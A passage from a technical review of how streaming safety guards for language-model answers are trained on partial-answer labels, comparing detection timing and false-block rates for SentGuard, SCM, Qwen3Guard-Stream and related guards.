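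One likely reason is that a safe answer to a harmful question may not be clearly safe until near its end. Lee and colleagues' training data consist of safe and unsafe answers to harmful questions. A guard trained on complete answers may rely on a closing warning or refusal that a partial answer does not yet contain.

Lee and colleagues also tested the guards on 108 harmless answers that contain alarming words, similar to advice on how to "gut" a fish. With repeated checks, the guard trained on complete answers blocked 79 of them and the prefix-trained guard blocked two. Prefix training may not explain the whole difference, because the guard trained on complete answers seems to have been trained without the 904 additional examples that teach a guard to pass such answers. Lee and colleagues kept these examples as complete texts because a short piece often lacks the context that shows the answer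 is harmless.

Llama Guard 3 blocked 12 of the 108 answers before the same prefix training and two after it. On the company test, the training cut the share of unsafe answers it missed from 24.7% to 5.5%, but raised the share of safe answers it blocked from 0.5% to 1.4%. Llama Guard 3 was made mainly for English, so much of the gain in detection may come from training on Korean examples.

A one-token verdict also makes each check faster. With 200 simultaneous requests on an H100 chip, the prefix-trained guard averaged 12.9 ms per request, compared with 19.6 ms for Llama Guard 3, which writes a longer verdict. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the guard from 15 GB to 5.4 GB without lowering its F1 on complete answers. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, 8-bit weights reduced the time from 34.9 ms to 21.8 ms.

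### Labels for sentence prefixes

Yu and colleagues use onset labels too, but they choose the prefixes more selectively. For each unsafe answer in StreamSafe, their annotations identify the earliest sentence with unsafe evidence, and most of the training prefixes come from around that point. Take an answer of 20 sentences in which the eighth is the first unsafe one:

| Prefix ends after | Label |
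|---|---|
| one sentence chosen at random from 1 to 6 | safe |
| sentence 7 | safe |
| sentences 8, 9 and 10 | unsafe |
| sentence 20 (the full answer) | unsafe |

The prefixes ending at sentences 7 and 8 differ by one sentence, so the guard has to learn what changed. For a safe answer of the same length, Yu and colleagues use the complete answer and one prefix that ends within the first six sentences. Safe answers therefore contribute no prefixes ending at sentences 7 to 19, although the guard has to judge such prefixes in use.

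SentGuard was trained in two stages, first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete conversations and prefixes, with the loss on prefixes weighted four times as heavily. Training took two hours on one data-centre chip. The guard predicts a label of "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", along with the type of response, a risk level and any categories of harm. It writes the label first so that the software can act on it before the rest of the output is finished.

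To measure the effect of the prefixes, Yu and colleagues also trained a version on complete conversations only:

| Test set | Training | Unsafe answers flagged within 1 sentence | Within 2 | Within 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | complete only | 53.9% | 61.3% | 70.8% |
| | complete and prefixes | 83.5% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| StreamSafe | complete only | 49.9% | 66.9% | 91.3% |
| | complete and prefixes | 54.6% | 89.8% | 96.3% |

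Training on prefixes made detection much earlier, the opposite of the result in the Korean tests. But Yu and colleagues do not report how many safe answers the version trained on complete conversations blocked. They argue that a lower threshold does not fully explain the gain, because the gain continues at later sentences. That argument is weak, since a lower threshold would also raise detection at later sentences.

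The comparison with other guards is more informative because it includes both measures. The closest competitor is the 8B streaming variant of Qwen3Guard, which also learned from partial answers and is twice as large as the 4B SentGuard:

| Test set | Flagged within 2 sentences: SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe answers flagged: SentGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.5% | 76.6% | 7.9% | 10.8% |
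| Safe-RLHF | 98.3% | 92.0% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 92.3% | 89.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 88.7% | 52.8% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 89.8% | 36.9% | 4.8% (calculated) | 12.6% |

On every test set, SentGuard detects more unsafe answers early. It flags clearly fewer safe answers on two test sets, about the same share on Safe-RLHF and slightly more on the others. Its advantage is largest on StreamSafe, whose test answers come from the same sources and follow the same labelling rules as SentGuard's training data. The WildGuardTest result is stronger evidence, because another team made that test set and SentGuard detects 36 percentage points more of the unsafe answers early while wrongly blocking half a point more of the safe ones.

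Yu and colleagues used the same training on four Qwen models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On StreamSafe, each flagged 89.6% to 89.8% of unsafe answers within two sentences. Yu and colleagues conclude that the training data matter more than the choice of model. They may be right, but all four models also had an F1 of nearly 99% on complete StreamSafe answers, so the test is probably too easy to show any benefit of a larger model.

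### Labels for individual words

Li and colleagues trained a monitor called SCM on FineHarm, which labels every word. FineHarm marks only the content words in harmful sentences as harmful, so the label can return to "benign" after the harm has passed. SCM has two classifiers on top of a shared language model. One scores each token as it arrives, using the prompt and the text so far. The other, used only in training, scores the complete answer at its last token, which helps the shared model learn what partial text may lead to.

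The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. Two of them measure the errors of the token classifier and the whole-answer classifier. The third links the two classifiers by a rule: if an answer is harmful, at least one of its tokens should be harmful. With A as the score of the whole answer and T as the highest score of any token, this loss is

−log(1 − A + A × T)

If the whole-answer score is 0.9 but no token scores above 0.2, the loss is −log(0.28), or about 1.27. Raising the highest token score to 0.8 reduces it to 0.20. The formula barely penalises the opposite error, a flagged token in a safe answer. If the whole-answer score is 0.1 and a token scores 0.9, the loss is 0.01. Only the ordinary labels for benign words discourage that error.

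The next table compares SCM with the classifiers of the same sizes that Li and colleagues trained on complete answers. All of them checked every token, and the false-block rates follow from the shares of harmless answers that they passed:

| Size | Training | Harmful answers caught | Safe answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | complete answers | 90.6% | 12.4% |
| | SCM without the linking rule | 89.9% | 1.1% |
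| | SCM | 95.2% | 3.9% |
| 1.5B | complete answers | 98.7% | 20.8% |
| | SCM without the linking rule | 91.5% | 6.5% |
| | SCM | 98.0% | 2.1% |
| 7B | complete answers | 98.4% | 36.8% |
| | SCM without the linking rule | 92.4% | 0.7% |
| | SCM | 97.2% | 2.3% |

At 0.5 billion parameters, SCM catches more harmful answers than the ordinary classifier and blocks fewer safe ones. At the two larger sizes, its detection rate is about one percentage point lower than the classifier's, and its rate of blocking safe answers is 19 to 35 points lower. The linking rule improves both rates only at 1.5 billion parameters. At the other sizes, it raises detection by about five points but also raises false blocks by two or three.

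The choice of word labels also has a large effect. Li and colleagues trained the 1.5B monitor on the two kinds of labels they had rejected after checking them by hand. With labels based on the differences between an uncensored model and a safety-trained one, the monitor caught 99.2% of harmful answers but blocked 17.4% of safe ones. With labels from a model that deleted as few words as possible to make the text harmless, it caught 91.0% and blocked 5.6%. With the FineHarm labels, it caught 98.0% and blocked 2.1%.

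It is unclear whether SCM's training helps it detect harmful answers earlier. SCM stopped over 80% of harmful answers within the first 30% of the text, but Li and colleagues give no comparable figures for the classifiers trained on complete answers.

### Finding the onset with sampled continuations

The Qwen team also needed labels for individual tokens, but produced them differently. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several language models wrote continuations from each prefix of an unsafe answer, and the generative Qwen3Guard classified the resulting answers. A prefix met this criterion if at least 85% of its resulting answers were classified as unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because this threshold agreed well with human labels in a pilot study.

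This test alone would place some onsets too early. If a user asks how burglars open padlocks, the sentence "Burglars often choose cheap padlocks" is harmless, but a group of poorly safeguarded models might continue it with instructions nearly every time. The team therefore also used a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to check whether the text so far was unsafe, regardless of what might follow. The onset is the first token at which both tests give an unsafe result. That token and all later ones receive the label of the full answer, and all earlier ones count as safe.

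Qwen's labels stay unsafe once an answer becomes unsafe, which suits a rule that stops an answer after two consecutive flags. FineHarm's labels would fit that rule less well because words such as "the" and "of" are not labeled harmful, even between harmful words. SCM instead counts flagged tokens wherever they appear. Under Qwen's labels, a harmless recipe that follows hacking instructions is also labeled unsafe, but this matters little if the guard has already stopped the answer.

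On the 813 unsafe answers that Kavumba and colleagues also used, the guard's first flag came within the marked sentence in nearly 86% of cases. This doesn't show that the guard is precise, because the marked sentence is usually the first one, and a guard that flagged every answer almost immediately would score about 91%.

The team also used 569 answers that include the generator's reasoning, which is longer and less orderly. The guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of these.

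The Qwen3Guard report gives no false positive rate for streaming. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the streaming variant blocked fewer safe answers than the ordinary one, but most of that advantage came from StreamSafe.

### Training a guard to forecast

Kavumba and colleagues also sample continuations, but they train their guard to predict the average score and do not convert it into a safe or unsafe label.

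In the answer about phone scams, suppose a model writes ten continuations after sentence 2. Four become scripts for a scam and six become advice on avoiding one. Another guard gives each harmful version a score of 0.90 and each harmless one 0.05:

target = (4 × 0.90 + 6 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.39

The guard learns to predict 0.39 from the question and the first two sentences. Copying the full answer's label would use only one continuation, so the target would be 1 if that answer contained a script and 0 otherwise. After sentence 3, every version contains part of the script, and the target rises to 0.90.

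Ten continuations give only a rough estimate. If 40% of possible continuations are harmful, a sample of ten will contain between two and six harmful ones about 90% of the time, which gives a target between 0.22 and 0.56. Kavumba and colleagues used 16, which reduces the variation. Errors on similar prefixes also partly cancel out during training.

Sampling takes a lot of compute, but only in training. An answer with 20 prefixes requires 320 continuations, each of which the scoring guard must judge. In use, the new guard runs only once per check. The targets can also pass on the scoring guard's mistakes. If that guard tends to flag harmless answers to alarming questions, the new guard will learn to predict harm after such questions. The onset labels for Qwen3Guard have a similar weakness, although there the second model can reject a prefix that is still harmless.

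In Kavumba and colleagues' own tests, their 8B guard flagged only slightly more unsafe answers on time than the 8B streaming Qwen3Guard, and it wrongly blocked only slightly fewer of the difficult safe answers in XSTest.

### Training on pairs of answers

The labels described so far specify when a guard should react, but the guard may still react to the question instead of the answer. Paired training data include a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question, which makes judging the question much less useful.

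For HaloGuard 2.0, retraining on such pairs greatly improved results on paired tests but barely changed F1 on ordinary ones. StreamSafe also contains safe and unsafe answers to the same or similar questions, which may partly explain why SentGuard detects unsafe text early while blocking few safe answers.

Lee and colleagues also used pairs, but their guard never receives the question. It therefore learns from the pairs mainly to distinguish refusing a harmful request from fulfilling it. It cannot learn from them how to judge an answer that is harmful only as a reply to certain questions.

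### Methods that use internal signals

NExT-Guard tracks selected signals inside an existing guard, so it does not need labels for individual tokens. In a timing comparison by Fang and colleagues, it matched the human-marked starts of unsafe text more closely than SCM and the streaming Qwen3Guard did, although both had been trained on such labels. Training on token labels therefore does not guarantee accurate timing, particularly if a language model or a simple rule produced the labels.

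All of these guards take text as input, so they work with any generator. Monitors such as Kelp and SingProbe instead use the internal activations of one particular generator. They take less compute to run but still need training labels, so their developers must also choose between giving each partial answer the full answer's label and marking where the unsafe text begins.

### Better guards and different settings

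A new training method is clearly worthwhile only if it improves either detection or the false-block rate without worsening the other on the same test, or if the gain is much larger than changing the threshold would give.

SentGuard has the strongest results by this standard. Averaged over five test sets, it caught more unsafe answers within two sentences and flagged fewer safe answers than any of the seven guards and general-purpose models it was compared with. The 0.5B version of SCM did better on both measures than a classifier of the same size trained on the same data. Lee and colleagues' prefix training also did better on both than their merged guard, though it flagged answers slightly later and included new Korean examples as well as new labels.

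The larger versions of SCM detected slightly fewer unsafe answers but blocked far fewer safe ones. A small adjustment to the ordinary classifiers is unlikely to have achieved the same result, because Li and colleagues had already tried several thresholds and stop rules for them. Lee and colleagues' comparison with training on complete answers provides weaker evidence, because they tested both versions only at a threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold might have removed some of the 39% of false blocks.

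The streaming Qwen3Guard mostly strikes a different balance from the ordinary version, with fewer false blocks but later detection. SCM's linking rule at two of the three sizes, and training a forecasting guard on the most harmful continuation instead of the average, also mostly shift the balance between false blocks and detection. SentGuard's sentence prefixes lead to earlier detection, but without the false positive rate, we can't tell how much of this comes from better judgment and how much from flagging more text.

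Most of these results come only from the methods' own developers. This is true of Lee and colleagues' prefix training, SentGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' forecasting guard, HaloGuard 2.0's paired training, and NExT-Guard. Several other teams have tested the streaming Qwen3Guard, usually to compare it with their own guard. Fang and colleagues tested SCM's timing in the same way, but the figures for its detection and false blocks come from Li and colleagues, who trained SCM on FineHarm and tested it on a held-out tenth of that data set.
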